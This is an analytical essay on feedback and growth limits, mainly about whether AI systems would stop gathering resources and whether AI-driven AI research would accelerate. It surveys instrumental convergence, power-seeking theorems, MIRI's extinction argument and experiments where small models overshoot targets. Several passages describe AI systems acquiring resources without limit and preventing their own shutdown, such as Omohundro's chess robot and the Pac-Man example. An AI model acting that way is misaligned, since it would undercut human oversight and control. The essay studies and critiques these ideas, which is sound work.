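To find the ceiling, a forecaster therefore has to understand the process, starting with what the brake is. For bacteria in a flask it is the food, and a biologist can weigh the sugar beforehand and estimate how many cells it will support. The fact that growth usually levels off is a much weaker reason to expect it to stop. It still helps when nobody can name a brake, because the record of similar series gives a rough chance that the trend will end, as in the damped forecasts. But that chance applies to a large group of series, and a process with a strong feedback loop may not belong to that group.

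The forecaster then needs to know whether growth itself strengthens the brake. It does for bacteria, which use up their own food. The cost of solar panels was also an obstacle in 2009, but growth reduced it. The same process can have both kinds of brake. As countries install more panels, they produce more electricity than people need at midday and its price drops, which makes the next panel less profitable. A brake that doesn't respond to growth, like the safety rods of Chicago Pile-1, works only if a person or a device applies it in time.

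Even a brake that strengthens with growth may take hold only at a level far beyond the forecast. Solar capacity can't exceed the roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the Earth. If capacity kept doubling at its average rate since 2009, it would pass that limit in the early 2060s. The growth therefore has to slow, but in 2009 this limit didn't help anyone forecast capacity for 2030. The biological limit on human births was equally remote in 1960. A useful forecast has to give the level at which the brake takes hold, at least to within a factor of ten, and allow for any delay before it does.

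That level also has to be compared with the point at which growth does harm, since the two may be unrelated. An epidemic is a textbook example of growth that limits itself. Suppose that each infected person infects three others at first, and that people who recover are immune. As the disease spreads, fewer people can still catch it. Once two thirds of the population have had it, each case leads to only one more on average, and new cases start to fall. In the simplest model, which assumes that people mix at random and don't change their behaviour, the outbreak dies out without intervention, but only after about 94 per cent of the population have been infected.

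## Would an AI system stop gathering resources once it had enough?

Many people would expect an AI system to collect the money, computers or raw materials it needs for a task and then stop. They assume it would become satisfied, as people and animals do. Hunger fades after a meal, which is an example of negative feedback. Extra purchases also bring diminishing returns, so a second car is worth less to a family than the first. Institutions impose limits too. A department has a budget, and a firm that tries to buy all its competitors will face scrutiny from a regulator.

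An AI system has nothing like hunger unless its training or its designers produce it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would want only modest resources if it had no rivals, perhaps enough to run its own mind and some virtual reality. He writes that the supposition is tempting because, beyond their basic needs, people mostly pursue wealth for comfort or for social reasons such as status and influence. He also warns more generally against reading human motives into machines. One of his examples, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the old magazine cover on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have assumed that a giant insect would find the same things attractive as a human does.

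Bostrom cites no experiment on how common the intuition is. The experiments on sales graphs, food webs and the beer game don't measure this either, because none of them included questions about an AI system's goals. One plausible guess is that people project their own satiety onto AI, but these studies did not test it. Even if an experiment confirmed it, whether AI systems stop gathering resources would be a separate question.

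### Why more resources could always help

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted", even without greed or a survival instinct. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. Space, time, matter and energy would also help it, as they would with almost any goal.

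Bostrom used the name instrumental convergence for the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources. He gives two reasons why an agent might never have enough. First, advanced technology could turn raw materials into almost anything, including faster computers, backup systems and defences, and such projects could use up more than one planet. Second, resources help an agent acquire more resources. If a spacecraft could copy itself, its builder would need to launch only one, and its descendants could then gather material across much of the universe. Because this would take the builder so little effort, even a tiny benefit would justify continuing.

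Diminishing returns do not by themselves make an agent stop gathering resources. They are commonly represented by valuing an amount *x* of resources at ln *x*, so that one more unit is worth about 1/*x*. If the agent must give up 0.001 on the same scale to get each unit, acquiring more is worthwhile until it has 1,000 units. But if resources help it acquire more, it gives up less for each unit as its holdings grow. If it gives up *k*/*x* per unit, acquiring more is always worthwhile when *k* is below 1 and never worthwhile when *k* is above 1. The returns diminish equally fast in every case, so whether the agent stops depends on how much it must give up for each additional unit.

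Bostrom's expanding agent would still hit a physical limit. Its probes would fill a sphere that grows at some fraction of the speed of light, so its volume would increase roughly as the cube of time. In the growth equation dx/dt = a·x^p, this corresponds to a *p* of two thirds, which is slower than exponential. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry the remaining matter out of reach, but this would not protect anyone living on the first planet the agent uses.

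On a single planet, growth could be much faster. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would probably cause human extinction, and that analysts underestimate this danger partly because they underestimate feedback loops and exponential growth. Self-replicating machines would need surprisingly few doublings to spread everywhere. Fifty doublings turn one gram into about a billion tonnes. Someone with exponential growth bias would underestimate that total, but it is relevant only if such machines exist, have enough material and energy, and meet no opposition.

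Bostrom acknowledges exceptions. If an agent can't easily gather resources, more of them may not be worth the effort. If it has equally powerful rivals, others may already have taken what it could reach. He writes that the strategic reasoning in such cases is not yet well understood.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time. The paper examines which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

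Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run reward reaches a fork. Going left leads to one final state, while going right lets it choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward is on the right. Going right is therefore optimal for three quarters of the arrangements, whatever the four rewards are.

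Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. They define a state's power as the reward an agent could obtain from there on, averaged over many reward functions. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can't leave has a power of ½, while a state that offers a choice between two such states has a power of ⅔.

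The result applies to shutdown because a switched-off agent has only one state left. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost stays in one "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of outcomes. For most reward functions, including ones quite unlike the game's score, a policy that maximises average reward avoids the ghost.

Turner and colleagues state several limits to their results. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but most real tasks are only partly observable, and trained systems are rarely optimal. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they don't yet know when seeking power would take power away from others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking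 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later includes this theory and extends it from optimal to learned policies.

In the theorem, "most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally, but developers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues accept this but say it may still be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

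Satiable goals, which an agent can fully meet, often produce a tie in this kind of count. If the goal is to have at least 100 paperclips and all four final states contain that many, left and right are equally good. An agent certain of this would have no reason to prefer the side with more options.

### A goal of 100 paperclips

Uncertainty can give an agent a reason to keep using resources after it has reached its goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had counted correctly and that every paperclip met the specification. Each check would be less useful than the last, but an agent that maximises its expected success would carry on as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

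Suppose an AI system's goal is to have at least 100 paperclips, and it is 99 per cent sure that it does. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, and a 101st paperclip adds nothing. Each extra unit of resources lets it make checks and repairs that cut its remaining doubt to a tenth.

| Extra units | Chance of success | Gain from the last unit | Value after a cost of 0.001 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
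| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.9979 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | 0.99699 |

If resources cost nothing, the system never stops, because every unit raises the chance of success a little. At a cost of 0.001 per unit, it buys one unit and stops, because the second would add only 0.0009. So whether the system stops depends on the cost of resources as well as on the goal.

Even at a cost of a billionth per unit, the system in this example would buy only seven units, because its doubt shrinks so quickly. It would buy far more if its doubt fell more slowly. Suppose the doubt is 0.01/(1 + *n*) after *n* units, so that the first unit halves it and the ninth brings it down to a tenth. The system would then buy two units at a cost of 0.001 each, but about 3,160 at a billionth each. How much a system with a satiable goal gathers therefore depends on how quickly more resources reduce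 its doubt, and nobody can determine that from the goal alone.

More resources may also fail to remove some of the system's doubt. If it is unsure whether its designers would count a bent paperclip, a larger computer may not help, and asking them would take fewer resources. Even if gathering resources had no downside, the system would keep doing it endlessly only if each further unit removed a little more doubt.

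### Brakes that designers could add

One proposal is to make the system satisfice, a word the economist Herbert Simon used for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing system might accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of producing 100 paperclips. In the example above, it could then stop immediately. But it could also accept a plan that buys a thousand extra units, or a plan to build a second AI that maximises the chance of success. The threshold allows the system to stop but doesn't make it prefer stopping, so what it does depends on how it chooses among the acceptable plans, for instance by taking the first one it finds.

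Designers could give the system a reason to stop by penalizing it for using resources or effort. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions that a goal of using as few resources as possible would limit an AI's growth. But the penalty has to be about the right size. At 0.01 per unit, the paperclip system would acquire nothing, even though one unit would have reduced its risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. The penalty also has to cover everything the system uses. If it applies only to the electricity used by the system's own computers, the system can rent computers elsewhere without penalty and again has no reason to stop.

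A third proposal is a homeostatic goal, which sets a target range so that both too much and too little count as failure. Body temperature is the usual example. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about their experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta point out that having too much of something harms an organism even with respect to that same thing. They cite Pihlakas's argument that target ranges lower the stakes of each objective and reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour.

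A target range would stop the paperclip system from making a million paperclips, but it would not necessarily limit what the system does to stay within the range. A system whose goal is to keep a room between 20 and 21 degrees for a century could improve its chances with spare generators, a private fuel supply and locks on the door. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent whose goals concern only one small region of space could use resources from everywhere else to defend it. Combining the target range with a penalty for using resources would help, but the designers would have to get both right.

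### Language models that went past the target

These arguments concern agents that pursue a goal consistently. Language models learn to continue text, much of it written by people, so they might pick up the human habit of stopping at enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could stay within limits. They ran ten trials of 100 steps per model. At each step, the model received the current figures, its reward, and the record of earlier steps, and answered with one or two whole numbers.

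There were four tasks:

- In the sustainability task, the model harvested potatoes that grew back faster when it left more in the ground, up to a limit.
- In the single-target task, it chose how much to consume in order to hold one internal level near a target while random changes pushed the level up and down.
- In the two-target task, it did the same for two independent levels.
- In the balancing task, it divided up to ten units per step between two totals, and each further unit added to a total earned less than the one before.

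With a single target, both models mostly kept the level close to it and, when the level was too high, waited for it to fall. With two targets, both models sometimes pushed one level far too high. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their target of 100 for about 40 steps. Then it began consuming several units for the second level at almost every step, and that level finished 227 above its target.

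In another trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25, and continued this way with a few interruptions until it was consuming 325 at step 99. The level ended 10,978 above its target. This was a runaway in the everyday sense, but the growth was slower than exponential. Consumption rose by about 5 units at a time, so the total grew roughly as the square of time, which corresponds to a *p* of ½.

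In one trial of the balancing task, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its units between the two totals. From step 11 it put all ten into the first, and it was still doing so at step 100, when the totals stood at 1,076 and 154. If the rewards followed a logarithm, one more unit would have been worth about seven times as much in the second total as in the first. Performance improved when Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a sentence recommending balance to the instructions, but GPT-4o mini still switched to adding to only one total in at least one trial.

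Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates, so we can't say how often the models switched from balancing goals to maximising. In some trials the models succeeded to the end, and in many they behaved sensibly for tens of steps before failing. Any such rates would be rough, because each model had only ten trials. Five failures out of ten would be compatible with a true rate between about 20 and 80 per cent.

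They suggest four explanations:

- The models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers instead of following the instructions.
- They may fall back on maximising, which is the usual assumption in reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards.
- Their training may have added up different objectives in a simple sum, which often makes it acceptable to neglect one of them.
- Long repetitive tasks may shift a model's internal state in a way that makes its behaviour more erratic.

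Copying fits the details best. It would explain why GPT-4o mini kept adding 5 to its previous answer, and why, in one trial of the sustainability task, the same model harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation until the end. The field was full, so a model that had fallen back on maximising would have harvested more. Simple addition of the rewards could explain why a model neglects one of two totals in the balancing task, but not why it overshoots a target, since overshooting lowers the reward even in a simple sum. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract also favours copying, and calls it an open question why the failures occur only with several objectives.

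Other long tasks have produced failures that don't look like maximising. Pihlakas and colleagues quote a summary of Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending machine business. Every model tested had some runs that went wrong, for reasons that included misreading delivery schedules and forgetting orders. These mistakes resemble those of beer game players who ignored the beer already on its way. The breakdowns were not clearly linked to the model's working memory being full.

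*BioBlue* is evidence that a language model can understand a limit and still go past it. It doesn't test Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, because extra consumption in the two-target task served no further purpose, did not help the model obtain more, and lowered its reward. An agent that gathered resources only as a means to its goals would have stopped. To test the resource argument, an experimenter could give models a satiable task in which extra resources reduce the risk of failure, vary what the models must give up to get them, and record when they stop acquiring more. The experiment would also need newer models, because the two in *BioBlue* are well behind the best systems of 2026. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ask whether models with more reinforcement learning in their training would do worse.

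### Objections to the resource-seeking argument

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine instrumental convergence, asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that such agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. He did not find a similar tendency towards acquiring resources or the remaining items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the tendencies he did find support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

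Someone who accepts Gallow's results could reply that resources often provide more choices or leave less to chance, as in the paperclip example. That is true in many situations, but it has to be shown for each one. Buying a warehouse gives a company more options if it can resell the building, but may leave it with fewer if it has to borrow the money and meet the lender's conditions.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face serious challenges. A central difficulty is that even if more power would help with most goals, as the theorems conclude, it does not follow that an agent will pursue it, or pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. In the paperclip example, the system can have a reason to acquire one more unit but no reason to acquire a second.

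*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines three versions of instrumental convergence, of different strengths, and finds something "importantly right" in the idea that power is a convergent goal. But it argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with limited power may have to choose between, say, money and political influence, and which is more useful depends on its goal, whereas near-absolute power would let it bring about almost any outcome. The argument would therefore apply much less to an office assistant with a small budget than to a superintelligence without rivals.

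Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the danger requires long-term goals. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to become a better player. Omohundro's robot differs because its goal covers all the games it could ever play. A deadline can therefore limit how long a system gathers resources, since any that arrive after it are useless.

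A general preference for getting resources sooner may not limit expansion the way the end of the game does in Grace's example. Bostrom considers an agent that values future resources less the later they arrive. It might still keep expanding, because it discounts the future costs of expansion at the same rate as the gains.

MIRI expects developers to build systems with longer-term goals because people want AI that can complete long, complicated tasks. Its example of a system that pursues a goal persistently is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever an opponent obstructs them. Yet Stockfish does not seek money or extra computers, because it can only choose chess moves. A persistent goal leads a system to gather resources only if the system can recognise that they are useful and has some way to obtain them.

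Much of the remaining disagreement is about where an AI system's goals come from. Critics can point out that developers choose what to reward and can test the result, so counting across random goals may be a poor guide to the systems they will build. MIRI replies that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and that training doesn't reliably produce the goals they intend. On that view, a developer who asked for 100 paperclips at a modest cost could not be sure the trained system had learned to stick to either the number or the cost.

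## Would AI that improves AI speed up or stall?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and remarks that many people have since questioned it.

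The positive feedback loop Good described doesn't have to run away, because each machine might improve on its predecessor by less than the last one did. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

Yudkowsky asks how large the returns are when an AI system uses its abilities to improve itself. He classifies the possible outcomes by the multiplication factor *k*, a term he takes from Chicago Pile-1. The outcome is an "intelligence fizzle" if *k* is below 1, an "intelligence combustion" if it is slightly above 1, and an explosion if it is far above 1.

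In the fizzle scenario, each further gain takes exponentially more work, so the gain is only the logarithm of the work. A system that puts in 1,000 units of work gains 6.908 units. If it adds that gain to its original 1,000 units and puts in the total, it gains 6.915, and a third round raises this by less than 0.00001. In the combustion scenario, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that was already growing exponentially. In the explosion scenario, an AI system rewrites its own software or obtains more computers without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky does not claim that AI resembles uranium, and he points out that an AI system might find a way round an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out.

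### Tools that improve tools

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that a small project could set off such an explosion. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints blog posts from 2008 in which Hanson points out that people have always used tools to make better tools. Sometimes a set of tools improves quickly because each helps to improve the others. These bursts usually end soon, and by his count no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

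Hanson's main example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

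In his comments on the posts, Yudkowsky says the key factor is how fast a process's output becomes an input to it, and he thinks this explains why human brains transformed the world while Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share their work, but people still had to do the thinking. The example is therefore good evidence about partly automated research but much weaker evidence about research that needs no people.

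In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman estimates what partial automation of AI research could achieve. If AI can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which is roughly like doubling the staff. If it can do 90 per cent, that is like having ten times the staff. The remaining tasks limit progress, however fast the automated ones become. Once AI can do every task, the limit is the number of computers available to run it, and Newman guesses that full automation would be like having a hundred times the staff.

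Newman doubts that even this would cause an explosion. He imagines a factory that spends $10 million a year on production and pays $5 million for research that makes production 3 per cent cheaper. The factory saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than sixteen years to recover the $5 million and can't finance ever more research from the savings. He expects AI research to face similar trouble. Computers for testing ideas would be scarce, text written by people would no longer be good enough to learn from, and easy improvements would run out.

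Newman also observes that the Earth still exists in its current form, so no self-reinforcing process in its history has gone completely out of control. But a process can do great harm before it reaches its limit, as an unchecked epidemic does.

Science as a whole has a loop of this kind, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. But the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that scientific progress has been roughly steady even though the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that research effort was rising while research productivity was falling across a range of industries, products and firms.

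This evidence makes an explosion less likely than Good thought, but it doesn't rule one out. If AI research were automated, better software would let the same computers do more research, whereas better products in ordinary industries don't directly add researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if the work done per month rises faster.

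### Papers per doubling

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to show how the two effects compete. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers.

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, progress slows down. The second doubling takes 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months, and the third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, progress speeds up. The second then takes 3 papers and 1.5 months, the third takes 4.5 papers and just over a month, and the model predicts infinitely many doublings within eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling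 takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses a more general law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In the notation used here, it is

growth rate of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

*A* is the software level, meaning how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. *L* is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With λ = 0.6, doubling the labour makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* would cut the growth rate by about 29 per cent if the labour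 stayed the same.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *L* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio λ/β is above 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is the number of times the software doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. In the growth equation dx/dt = a·x^p, *p* is 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic when *r* is above 1.

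Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last if β = 0.5 (*r* = 1.2), and about 11 per cent more if β = 0.75 (*r* = 0.8). The table assumes the first doubling takes one month in both cases.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the 2nd doubling | 0.93 months | 1.11 months |
| Length of the 10th doubling | 0.54 months | 2.55 months |
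| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.5 months | 16.7 months |
| Time for 20 doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) | 11.2 months | 63.9 months |
| Time until the formula reaches infinity | 14.9 months | never |

"Stall" is a misleading word for the right-hand column, because software with an *r* of 0.8 keeps growing without limit, though more and more slowly, unlike the neutron population in a reactor below its threshold. By the month in which the other formula reaches infinity, this software has improved more than 600-fold. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about 30-fold within a year. They think this might be comparable to the present yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also benefit from more and better hardware.

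A ceiling on software improvement would narrow the difference between the two columns. If software could improve only 1,000-fold before reaching its physical limits, both columns would reach the same level, about nine months apart. The room for improvement therefore matters as much as whether *r* is above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models the distance to those limits and the speed-up when AI first takes over the research.

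The formula leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. It counts a better system as more researchers of the same ability, although a million copies of a poor researcher might never find what one good researcher would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency and capability separately. In its model, better software increases the research done with each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

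### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles every 9 months while cumulative effort doubles every 12, *r* is 12/9, or about 1.3. The table gives estimates by Epoch AI, some as reported by Eth and Davidson.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
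|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | large |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | large |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | large |

The chess figure is based on the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test every proposed change and estimate how much it strengthens the program. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests. The result is a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the true value could well be above it.

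For the other four fields, Epoch AI had a single average growth rate for the software and the number of authors publishing on the subject. One data point per field is too little to test whether the formula fits. The estimate is not significantly above 1 in any of the four.

Epoch AI and Eth and Davidson draw different conclusions from these numbers. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess, because chess has the best data, and does not find strong evidence that software alone could drive an explosion. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision more relevant to advanced AI, and they think *r* is probably above 1. Both choices are reasonable, so the data do little to settle the question. Also, the vision data measure how efficiently developers can train a system, while the loop in the formula depends on how efficiently they can run it.

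Research effort is hard to count for language models, the systems at the centre of the dispute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first counted papers on language processing and got a central estimate above the one for vision. But designers of language models have borrowed ideas from other fields, including residual connections from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses the work behind those ideas.

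Ho and Whitfill then estimated how fast research inputs grew at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Measured in natural logarithms, its computing budget grew by 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85. They guessed that computing power accounted for about two thirds of its research effort. The efficiency of training language models grew by about 1.1 a year on the same scale. Dividing 1.1 by the weighted average of the inputs gives an *r* of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. This method leaves out research done elsewhere, for example at universities. If that research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, total effort did too, and the true *r* is higher.

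Estimates of the returns to research effort are much lower for the American economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues estimated them at about 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. If AI research behaved like the average industry, software progress without additional computers would slow sharply.

### Whether computers are the bottleneck

The calculations so far leave out the computers that AI researchers need to test their ideas. If the number of computers is fixed, a larger workforce has to share the same number of experiments.

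Suppose that computing power counts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, so that doubling labour alone multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the effective *r* to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1. In the first worked case, *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.4, and each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last instead of 7 per cent less time.

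Even that assumption is mild, because under it more labour always helps a little. If researchers can't do without experiments, extra labour eventually achieves nothing. Economists measure how easily labour can replace computers with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for missing computers, but if it is below 1, the shortage of computers limits progress however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be below zero, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier. In that case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

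Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. If computing power per employee rises by a larger percentage than its relative price falls, σ is above 1. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that labour can readily replace computing power.

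They then assumed that researchers need a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest current models, rather than a certain amount of computing power. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

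The two results support opposite conclusions about an explosion, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little, because the method depends on changes over time. If the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the second could be "badly wrong". Epoch AI's Josh You later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, a gap too large to ignore even though the categories may not be the same.

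Much therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms let each experiment use less computing, so a fixed stock of computers could run more and more of them. This works if small experiments are enough, but if experiments must keep pace with the largest models, the number developers can run stays the same, because they use the same algorithms to make those models larger. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. If AI systems became steadily better than people at this, the bottleneck would ease.

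*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that the benefits of new algorithms may depend on larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many new algorithms pay off only on ever larger computers, even a large number of good ideas might be of little use until someone builds those computers. But developers may have looked for algorithms that suited large models because they were building large models. If their stock of computers were fixed, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work better on the computers they have.

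Time is a separate constraint. Ho and Whitfill note that Jones's formula sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. But real experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Eth and Davidson add that training each new generation of AI can take months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that such limits could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research.

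### The loop in 2026

AI already contributes to AI research, so researchers can try to measure this feedback loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, tried to do so in a paper published in September 2026. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and computers stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

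The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score for an AI system's ability. Judging by past models, doubling the efficiency of the software raises the score by about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort are both estimated to have been tripling every year, which implies that doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency. For progress to accelerate by itself, doubling efficiency must then at least double research effort, so each point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

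To estimate how much each point now adds to productivity, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming assistant. Studies had not then established that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. By mid-2026, Anthropic's best model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 16 points higher than the February 2025 model. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

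At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about half. This amplifies progress, but research effort would have to double for the loop to sustain an acceleration. Engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points to reach that threshold.

The fourfold gain is the most doubtful number, and it comes from employees' own estimates. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent per point. Labour is also just one part of research effort, so a gain for engineers raises total research effort by less.

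Other errors could push the result the other way. The 15 per cent threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. With that estimate, their formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 17 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to be rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

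More recent figures from the companies also suggest a stronger loop, but nearly all are self-reported. According to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the lines of code added per engineer per day at the company rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also compared Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made better choices than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI, and is only weak evidence of how much the company benefits.

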